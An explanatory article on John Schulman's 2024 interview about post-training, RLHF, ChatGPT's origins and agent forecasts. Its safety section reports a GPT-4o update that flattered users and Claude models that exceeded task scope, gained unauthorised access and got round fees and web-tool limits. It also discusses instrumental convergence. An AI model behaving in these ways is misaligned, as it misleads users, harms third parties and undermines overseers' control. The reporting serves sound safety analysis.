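# John Schulman's May 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on post-training, agents and an early AGI

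## Who was John Schulman in May 2024, and what did he work on?

John Schulman is an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In the spring of 2024 he led OpenAI's post-training team, which turns raw language models into assistants people can use. On 15 May 2024 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers at length on his podcast, published a conversation with him about that work and where it might lead. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) runs for an hour and 35 minutes.

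Patel's transcript of the episode splits the conversation into seven parts. The first is about training and the abilities Schulman expected to come from it. The second, which starts about 17 minutes in, is about what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI, here roughly an AI that can do a skilled colleague's work) arrived early. The other five cover reasoning, the history of ChatGPT, what makes a good researcher in this area, human oversight of companies run by AI, and the general state of the research. The second part is headed "Plan for AGI 2025", but 2025 was a scenario that Patel put to Schulman, who answered that he did not expect AGI the next year and that it could be two or three years instead. The subtitle's phrase "plan for 2027 AGI" probably comes from that answer.

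They recorded the conversation some time before it came out. Schulman mentions the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, as something the company is "releasing", and Patel remarks that he got to read it beforehand. OpenAI published the document earlier in May 2024. So Schulman was speaking as the head of post-training, before the departures in the week of the episode's release that put him in charge of OpenAI's alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. (Patel has him leading the post-training team; RetailWire's *John Schulman Leaving OpenAI for Rival AI Startup Anthropic* (2024) has him as its co-leader.)

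### From knot-tying robots to PPO

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. He told Kara Manke of Berkeley News that time in the roboticist Pieter Abbeel's laboratory led him to switch to computer science. One of his early projects was to get a two-armed robot to tie knots, with the aim of eventually doing surgical stitching. He decided that the methods were too fragile, because every demonstration needed so much engineering of its own. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data were then giving good results in computer vision, and he concluded that the way to bring them to robotics was reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to earn a higher score. He cofounded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing the doctorate. He told Manke that people there could talk about AGI without seeming crazy.

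His best-known papers from those years address a practical difficulty in RL. RL trains a policy, a rule that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each possible action. After a batch of trials, the algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that scored well. If it shifts too far after one batch, the policy can get worse, and the next batch then comes from the worse policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) described a procedure that in theory improves the policy at every step, and a practical approximation to it that learned simulated swimming, hopping and walking as well as Atari games. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) kept some of the benefits of that method in a much simpler algorithm, PPO. Standard methods of the time made one update from each sample of experience, while PPO makes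 several passes over the same data, so it learns more from each trial.

Neither paper is about language, but OpenAI later used PPO for the last step of turning language models into assistants.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage, the model works through a vast body of text, mostly from the web and including code, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, the negative natural logarithm of 0.25; at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.69. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

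Post-training is all the later training that gives the model a chosen behaviour. The classic recipe has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Schulman co-wrote, is the fullest public account of it from OpenAI in this period. The paper describes the InstructGPT models, which were trained from GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model of 2020.

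The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model is trained to imitate those answers. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers trying out earlier models. As in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and better-chosen set of text.

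In the second step people compare answers. Writing an excellent answer is slow and hard; picking the better of two is easier. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the lot, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from a single sitting. On these pairs they trained a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The numbers get their meaning from the following rule, where r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B:

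P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores much harder in the opposite direction. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers written by the contractors had an average score of zero.

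Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers they had never seen with 69.6%. This is close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another. Reasonable people therefore differed on more than a quarter of the pairs, and the reward model reduces their differences to one number.

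The third step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (People also use the name for the second and third steps together.) The model from step one receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the model towards answers with higher scores. The trial ends there, after one prompt and one answer. With the score alone as the target, however, the model would drift towards whatever strange text happens to get a high number out of an imperfect reward model. So the quantity that training maximises has a second term:

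r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the starting model from step one gives that answer, and π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model now in training gives it. If the answer has become ten times as likely as at the start, the logarithm is 2.3. If β is 0.1, for example, the penalty is 0.23, which reduces a reward of 1.5 to 1.27. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

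Even with the penalty, RLHF made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reversed most of this loss by mixing some ordinary pre-training into the third step.

The effect was large for the amount of data involved. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. The judges came from the same pool as the people whose preferences had trained the model, but a separate group of labellers showed much the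 same preferences, which eases what would otherwise be a serious worry about bias.

### The making of ChatGPT

Schulman came to language models from outside OpenAI's work on training with human preferences. He told Manke that the company's safety team had begun that work with a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others, which used human preferences to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics, and that the team had then moved on to summarising text. GPT-2, the 2019 model, impressed him but did not convince him that it would change everything. After GPT-3, he changed what he and his team worked on.

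His own first project in the area was WebGPT, which he describes to Patel as question answering with web browsing. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), with Schulman as last author, gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model saw a written summary of the page and issued a command to search, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage as a reference. When it had enough quotations, it wrote an answer citing them, so that labellers could check the facts without doing their own research. The training data consisted of about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Labellers preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. It used no RL, and it worked better than PPO with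 the same reward model.

WebGPT answered one question at a time, and Schulman told Patel that this needed to change. People want to ask follow-up questions, and sometimes the model should ask one itself when a question is ambiguous. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but from the examples in the papers, he thought they were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character, and were no use for reworking a piece of code.

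His group built its conversational assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and soon noticed that the assistant was good at helping with code. They kept browsing as a feature for a while, then played it down because the model could answer so much without it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI's main RL effort at the time was the instruction-following models it sold to developers, and that effort produced the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. Schulman recalls them as sometimes amazing, often unreliable and occasionally unhinged, and says that people "forgot about chat for a little while". His team kept working on chat and ended up mixing the instruction and chat data to get the strengths of both.

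The resulting model was easier to use and better at recognizing what it could and could not do. Schulman attributes this to chat being a clearer task. The older models in effect had to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which he thinks confused both the model and the person labelling its output. For example, it was unclear whether a helpful completion of half a letter should finish the letter or comment on it. By contrast, everyone has some idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Because labellers shared that idea, the model ended up with a more coherent personality and behaved sensibly in a wider range of situations.

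The InstructGPT work gives this some support. Some of its prompts contained no instruction, only the opening of a story for the model to continue, and Ouyang and colleagues had to tell labellers to guess what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. But the labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, no less often than researchers had on an earlier summarising task, so the vagueness cannot have ruined the labels. Schulman gives no figures for how much clearer the chat data was.

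OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Schulman told Manke that few people at the company were excited, because they already had GPT-4, a much stronger model. He said the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who had tried the chatbot liked it but didn't rave about it. Its success surprised him, and he thought it succeeded because it was easy to use, its rate of made-up answers had perhaps just dropped below what people would tolerate, and users showed each other what it could do.

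Patel asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold. "Not exactly", said Schulman. He could not remember which models the service had offered, but if they included GPT-3.5, he thought an outsider could have come fairly close. He said a single round of training on answers written by people would not have been enough, because even very good human writing is hard for a model to fit exactly. An outsider without RL would have needed several rounds in which the model wrote answers, people edited them and the model trained on the edited versions. He compared this process to RL because it keeps the training text close to what the model can already produce. OpenAI had also released another RL-trained instruction model shortly before ChatGPT. Schulman said that adding a chat window to that model would have come "decently close" too, though it wrote poetry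 better than it stated facts or described its own limits. On this account, outsiders had access to most of what they needed, and much of OpenAI's lead came from having done more rounds of editing and training.

### After the interview

Schulman's job was about to change when the episode came out on 15 May 2024. The day before, OpenAI (2024) announced that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at that time. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Leike posted "I resigned", also on 14 May.

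Leike gave his reasons that Friday, 17 May. He said his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) also quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that there was a lot more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. The same day, the company confirmed that it had folded the team into its other research groups. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit* (2024) reported that Schulman would be the scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work.

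He held the post for less than three months. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*, he announced on X on the evening of Monday 5 August that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival developer. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. In his message, which Goldman (2025) quotes at length in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, he also wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and he called its leaders very committed to that research. This is hard to reconcile with what Leike had written in May, although Leike was describing the months before Schulman took over.

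Schulman did not stay long at Anthropic either. The company confirmed his exit on 5 February 2025, according to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025), but he wrote in a post, which appears in Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic*, that he had left a week earlier. On 18 February, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, presented her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, which had about 30 employees. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) lists Schulman as its chief scientist. He still had that title in September 2026, when he returned to Patel's podcast for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

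## What did he say post-training does to a model, and is it safe?

Schulman told Patel that a base model, before any post-training, can "take on all of these different personas". Depending on the text it is given, it can write like a patient teacher, a forum troll or a legal department. He also called the base model very calibrated, which means roughly that continuations it gives a 70% probability turn up about 70% of the time.

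Post-training targets a much narrower range of behaviour. It produces one persona, a helpful assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks rather than imitating a person.

### How far a few examples go

No company can write training examples for every language, subject and odd request, so it matters a lot whether the persona carries over to situations the examples don't cover. Schulman thought it largely did. He said that a model fine-tuned only on English conversations also behaves well in Spanish, though it sometimes replies in the wrong language, and that a model fine-tuned only on text behaves reasonably with images. He also recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would agree to send an email or call an Uber and then claim to have done it. The team added examples, "something like 30" as Schulman remembered, in which the assistant explains that it lacks such an ability. These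 were mixed in with all the other data, and he said the behaviour extended to all sorts of abilities that the examples did not cover.

Near the end of the interview, Patel returned to the point, saying he had heard that a model can help with a tool such as FFmpeg, a program for converting video, only because somebody wrote closely matching examples. Schulman disagreed. He said the base model had already been trained on the manuals and plenty of scripts, and that a prompt with a few good examples is enough to get answers out of it. He added that even a reward model trained on helpfulness without any technical questions would carry over to technical subjects to some extent.

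In this view, post-training mostly selects among things the base model can already do. Thirty examples could hardly teach a network what email is, but they might be enough to select the behavior of an assistant that doesn't claim to have an email account.

The evidence for this is thin, because Schulman was recalling what his team had seen and gave no controlled comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had reported something similar, though. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages although almost all its training prompts were in English, and it too sometimes answered in English. Schulman acknowledged that nobody can afford to train many models the size of GPT-4 on different mixtures of data, and that he knew of no public results on whether training on code improves reasoning in ordinary language. If a small model failed to generalise, a large one still might, because he expected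 small models to rely more on memorisation.

He was no more confident of predicting generalisation when he returned to Patel's podcast in September 2026. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary and translation of that conversation, reports him saying that the most important advances often come from kinds of generalisation that nobody had reason to expect. One of his examples was that training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on tasks without them. This unpredictability also matters for safety, because if 30 good examples can change how a model behaves in general, a small amount of bad data might do so too, and nobody could be sure beforehand how far the change would spread.

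### What 100 Elo points mean

Patel said that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo score about a hundred points above that of the original release, and asked whether post-training explained all of the gain. Schulman replied, "Most of that is post-training."

Elo ratings come from chess. For chatbots, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the ratings are set so that the difference between two models predicts how often each will win:

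P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

For a difference of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is 0.64. The newer GPT-4 should win about 64 comparisons in every 100, where two equal models would win 50 each. (The reward model uses the same curve on a different scale, where 100 Elo points correspond to a difference of 0.58 between two reward scores.) Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, which corresponds to about 300 points. The judges and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first round of post-training produced a much larger gain than the later refinements to GPT-4.

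Schulman attributed the later gains to better data, more data, more rounds of deploying a model and collecting new data, and changes in what the company asks labellers to record. Together, he said, these help as much as a good deal of extra computing power would. At the time OpenAI used far more computing power for pre-training than for post-training, and he expected post-training's share to grow. One argument for this is that a good model's output is better than most of the web, so it makes sense for the model to learn from its own thinking instead of imitating more web pages.

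OpenAI published no breakdown of the 100 points, so outsiders can't check how much came from post-training. An Elo score also measures which answers people prefer, so a model can gain points if its answers are more accurate, more agreeable or better laid out.

### Bullet points and "delve"

Chatbots from different companies had come to sound alike by then. Patel complained that they were formal and dull, turned everything into bullet points and constantly used the word "delve". He asked whether the labellers or the training method had caused this.

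Schulman thought the models' style was partly just what people like. People like bullet points and structured answers, he said, and often big dumps of information too. He attributed the excessive length to labellers usually judging one message at a time. A short reply that asks a clarifying question may be the best move in a conversation, but on its own it looks less complete than an answer that covers every possibility. Readers might also want the model to get to the point more when they have to watch the words appear one by one than when they get the whole text at once and can skim it.

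To explain why chatbots overuse "delve", Schulman suggested that some labellers paste the task into their favourite chatbot and hand in its answer, so one company's model unintentionally learns from another's. This could explain how the habit spreads between companies, but not where it began. Taste is a poor explanation, since it is hard to see why labellers all over the world would share a fondness for one verb. Schulman had caught himself using the word and wondered whether he had picked it up from the model.

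The labellers were a mixed group. Schulman suggested picturing people who do odd jobs on remote-work sites such as Upwork. Those who worked on science and technical tasks were more likely to be in India or other middle-income countries, while those who worked on English writing were more often in the United States. He rated the current labellers highly and said some were at least as good at the tasks as OpenAI's own researchers, and much more careful.

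In 2024 Schulman was fairly relaxed about this. OpenAI was working on livelier writing and had made some progress. By September 2026, according to 张, he saw a drawback in RL itself, saying that models trained with it keep reusing the same themes and character names, which noticeably narrows the range of their creative writing. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the same loss of variety as a side effect of training on preferences. One of its odder examples is models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry. A plausible explanation is that a reward model scores each story separately, so a theme that scores well keeps scoring well however often it is reused, and nothing in the score rewards variety.

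Companies had also become more deliberate about copying each other's models. In 2024 Schulman expected that some smaller companies were training on the outputs of other companies' models. He thought the leading companies probably were not, because it broke the terms of service and would hurt their pride. In 2026 he said that many open models are trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude and that all of them now write like it. This monoculture worried him.

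### Learned preferences and written rules

Instead of relying on labellers' choices, which bring in so many accidents, a company could write down what it wants. Patel asked which approach would guide a future GPT-6 or GPT-7. Schulman saw merit in both. A reward model can learn subtleties in people's preferences that would be hard to put into an instruction manual. But he guessed that a shorter document could capture most of what a large set of comparisons contains, because bigger models already have concepts of what people find helpful, and even complex moral theories, that they can "latch onto". The document would still have to be fairly long, but it would only have to pick out one style and one morality from the many the model has learned.

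The Model Spec is OpenAI's attempt at such a document. Schulman said the company wanted something that people could act on, not a list of nice-sounding principles, so it contains many examples of unobvious situations with the reasoning for each. It also deals with conflicts between four classes of stakeholder:

- the end user, who is typing into ChatGPT or another app;
- the developer, who builds an app on OpenAI's models;
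- OpenAI itself, which does not want its models to expose it to legal risk;
- the rest of humanity, including people who never use the product.

Schulman stressed that the list of stakeholders was not necessarily in order of priority, and added that the model itself might one day be a fifth, though "we're not there yet". The rough rule was that the model should follow the instructions of users and developers, without being paternalistic or pushing OpenAI's own opinions, until doing so harms other people.

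Written rules can handle some conflicts better than a reward model. Suppose a developer builds a maths tutor that should give only hints, and a pupil demands the answer. Labellers who see only the pupil's question may well prefer the full answer, and a reward model would learn from their choice. A rule can set whose instruction takes priority, but somebody has to decide what the rule should be, and Schulman admitted that it was not always obvious how to resolve such conflicts. For higher-stakes uses, such as AI systems that replace a company's staff, he said that RLHF as it stood might not be enough.

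He emphasized this human role more in 2026. 张 reports that Schulman called choosing the right goal the first part of alignment, ahead of getting a model to pursue it. He said post-training teams need so many people because people have to judge how the model should behave in countless situations. He expected people to keep deciding what we want even if AI took over all the technical work.

### Is a model that seeks approval safe?

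Schulman told Patel that the way OpenAI trained its models with RLHF "does feel very safe", even though the models were very smart. The model is only trying to produce a message that pleases a person, he argued, and it has "no concern about anything else in the world". The set-up of the training gives this some force. A trial ends after one answer, so nothing that happens afterwards can raise the score, and a plan to gain influence next week would earn nothing. (The habit of judging single messages, which Schulman blamed for long-winded answers, is part of what makes the method feel safe.)

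But the argument depends on the trained model's goals matching what the training rewards, and these may differ. Schulman touched on this when Patel asked whether RLHF gives a model something like a drive, a goal or an impulse. He said that models do, to some extent, have drives and goals "in some meaningful way", but that the satisfaction people get from reaching a goal has more to do with the learning algorithm than with the finished model. A finished model receives no rewards. It has tendencies that earned rewards during training, and a tendency to please labellers is only one possibility.

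Even a model trained only to produce messages that people approve of can do harm. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The company's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The problem was that the model had become better at what Schulman described, producing messages that people approve of. The episode is evidence that such a model may not be safe in the everyday sense, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot would seek power.

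Schulman thought agents were different, because one that carries out a long series of actions with tools might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" along the way that would make no sense to a person. He thought its only incentive would still be to produce a very good result at the end.

This brought him to instrumental convergence, the argument that an agent might seek power, resources and survival whatever its goal, because they help with almost any task. Schulman found it hard to believe that this would happen with a well-specified task. He could not see why a model asked to build an app with Flask, a set of Python tools for making small websites, would first want to take over the world. He conceded that a task like "make money" might lead to nefarious behaviour.

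The Flask example works because an ordinary web app takes little effort, while taking over the world would be slow and very likely to fail. Even a single-minded coder would do better to write the code. But an agent might take less extreme steps, such as using a password it happens to find, getting round a paywall, or switching off a test that keeps failing. These take little effort and help finish the job.

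Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to this part of the interview within a week of its release. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024), he called the answer on instrumental convergence "worrisome". He thought Schulman was dismissing the dangers that an AI with a bounded task would act outside the task's intuitive scope and that it would do things no human had expected. He credited Schulman with understanding the basic idea and admitting the problem with "make money", which is the kind of command people are likely to give.

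Schulman and Mowshowitz were partly talking about different things. Schulman denied that a bounded task would lead to a takeover, though he had himself brought up the wacky intermediate actions that worried Mowshowitz. A model can go beyond the scope of its task even if it has no goal of taking over.

On that narrower question, the evidence from 2026 favours Mowshowitz. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with a definite end, which was to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, even though the task was about as well specified as a Flask app. The circumstances made this more likely than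 in ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the exercise was about breaking into things.

Four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a simulation makes a different kind of error from one that knowingly attacks a real company. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. This is some reassurance that such incidents are rare, but it does not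 give a rate comparable to the institute's 21%, because in most of those transcripts the model may have had neither the opportunity nor a reason to break in anywhere.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are much milder, and closer to the wacky actions that Schulman had predicted. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Schulman was right that such things would happen and that they need not have serious effects. His description of the incentive also fits several of the cases,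 since a model that gets past a fee to reach some data may be doing so only to get the data, though that doesn't leave the website's owner any better off.

None of these incidents shows a model seeking to take over, so they don't contradict Schulman's narrower claim about the Flask app. But they are a weak test of it, because the argument from proportion relies on a takeover being far harder than the task, and this becomes less true as systems become more capable. They also provide little evidence about "make money". The security exercise ended once the model had the data, whereas making money has no such endpoint, and money is also a resource that helps with everything else.

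## How soon did he expect agents that could carry out whole projects, and was he right?

Schulman made his clearest forecast in the first few minutes, when Patel asked what models would be able to do by the end of 2024 and after another five years. He said they would manage much more involved tasks "even in one or two years", which means between May 2025 and May 2026. His example was a whole coding project. In 2024 a model would typically suggest how to write one function, but he imagined one that could take high-level instructions, write the files, test them, look at the output and perhaps repeat the process.

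His other forecasts were looser.

- Models would use websites made for people just by looking at them, once their vision got "a bit better". He gave no date. He didn't expect anyone to rebuild the whole web for AI, though he thought some sites would benefit from a good text version.
- The assistant would become more like a colleague who knows everything done on a project so far, makes suggestions unprompted and works in the background. Patel proposed the end of 2024 or 2025 for an assistant that works with you on your screen. Schulman said he "definitely" expected things to move in that direction, which is not quite agreeing to the date.
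- AI would replace his own job in "maybe five years", or around 2029. Patel had asked for his median estimate.

Schulman raised "two or three years" only as a possibility while discussing Patel's scenario. He did not forecast AGI for 2027, though the episode's subtitle suggests he did. But he couldn't name the main weaknesses that would still separate a model with long-term coherence from a human colleague.

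### Training on long tasks

Patel said models could work coherently for about five minutes and asked what would get them to an hour, a week or a month. Schulman answered that hardly anyone had trained them for longer work and that most of the training data covered single steps. He expected any kind of training on long projects to make models a lot better at them, whether it scored the final output or each step, and he saw a lot of "low-hanging fruit" because the area was new.

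In software, the end result is easy to score because the tests either pass or fail, but a single score gives little information about which of the model's several hundred steps went wrong. Scoring each step gives more guidance, but then somebody has to judge all the steps.

Schulman also expected stronger models to recover from errors that left the models of 2024 stuck, and to learn this from only a few examples. A fairly modest gain in reliability can double the length of task a model can do. For example, suppose a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time. If it never recovers, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Repairing half of its mistakes would double that to 138 steps.

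Patel asked whether each increase in task length would take ten times as much computing power. Schulman thought longer tasks would need more intelligence and cost more to train on, but he doubted that the relationship would follow a clean law. He said people probably use the same mental machinery to plan a month ahead and ten years ahead, and language can describe any timescale. If models work the same way, they might reach a certain level and then suddenly handle much longer tasks.

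No sudden jump had appeared by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year as companies scaled up RL. Progress turned out somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten and joined Schulman on the September 2026 podcast, has an explanation that would be compatible with Schulman's guess. As 张 reports it, a model may leap from passing a single task 0.5% of the time to passing it 90% of the time, but the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly. This is plausible, though it is more an analogy than a measurement.

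### Thinking before answering

The models lacked long-term coherence, and Schulman said they also struggled "to really think hard about things". Patel had heard of fixing this by training a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, or by having it write out its reasoning at length when in use. Schulman expected the best results from doing both.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did both. OpenAI used RL to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and it did better with more of that training and with more time to think. Schulman's prediction came true within four months, but he deserves only modest credit for foresight, because he worked at the company building the model. The same goes for his remarks about long tasks. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, later described reasoning in similar terms in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed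 for AGI Have Already Been Made*, where he pointed to an "overhang" of computing power, data and better algorithms that companies had yet to use.

RL then worked better than most of the industry had expected. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra and the other guest in September 2026, gave two reasons, according to 张. First, companies now put large amounts of synthetic reasoning text into a middle stage of training, which takes the model about 80% of the way before RL starts. Second, imitation trains a model to match every token of an example, including the irrelevant ones, whereas RL trains it only on whether the answer was right, so irrelevant tokens don't obscure the useful signal.

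### From five minutes to a working week

The best-known measure of how long a task models can finish comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form the curve is

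P(success) = σ( b · (log h − log t) )

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that turns reward scores into probabilities. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

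Greenblatt put the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. As a rough calculation, going from Patel's "five minutes" to an eight-hour working day is a 96-fold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. Counting from the date of the interview, that would take 3.8 years at 210 days per doubling, until early 2028, or 2.4 years at 135 days, until October 2026.

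This is only an illustration, because Patel meant how long a model could keep working before it lost track of the task, while METR's horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The doublings may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. On that finding, the first 2.6 of the 6.6 doublings should have been relatively easy.

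Progress was faster than either calculation had predicted. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The best estimates passed eight hours around the beginning of 2026, some 20 months after the interview. By then the error bars were very wide (5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

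METR dealt with this by adding much longer tasks, and some more open-ended ones, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A 40-hour working week would put GPT-6 Astra at about that upper figure.

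The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

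Schulman was right about coding, though it happened nearer the end of his window than the beginning. In mid-2025 the best models could do a couple of hours' work about half the time, which is a small project at most. By May 2026 they could do the same with a day's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar sequence among the company's engineers, who first copied snippets out of a chatbot, then used agents that wrote and edited code, sometimes whole files, and then used agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Schulman took up coding agents too. According to daily.dev's summary of his interview with Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, he used Cursor and Claude Code, along with GPT-5 Pro for searching the literature and working through ideas.

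### Taste, websites and memory

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and an automatic check, and the people whose times METR used to measure task length started without background knowledge, like a new hire. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

When Patel asked what might still hold models back after long-task training, Schulman suggested that human experts might have better taste or deal better with ambiguity, and that this could matter for research. METR's November update tested these abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These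 are only two kinds of task, and staff at one organisation judged the first, but the results are consistent with Schulman's suggestion.

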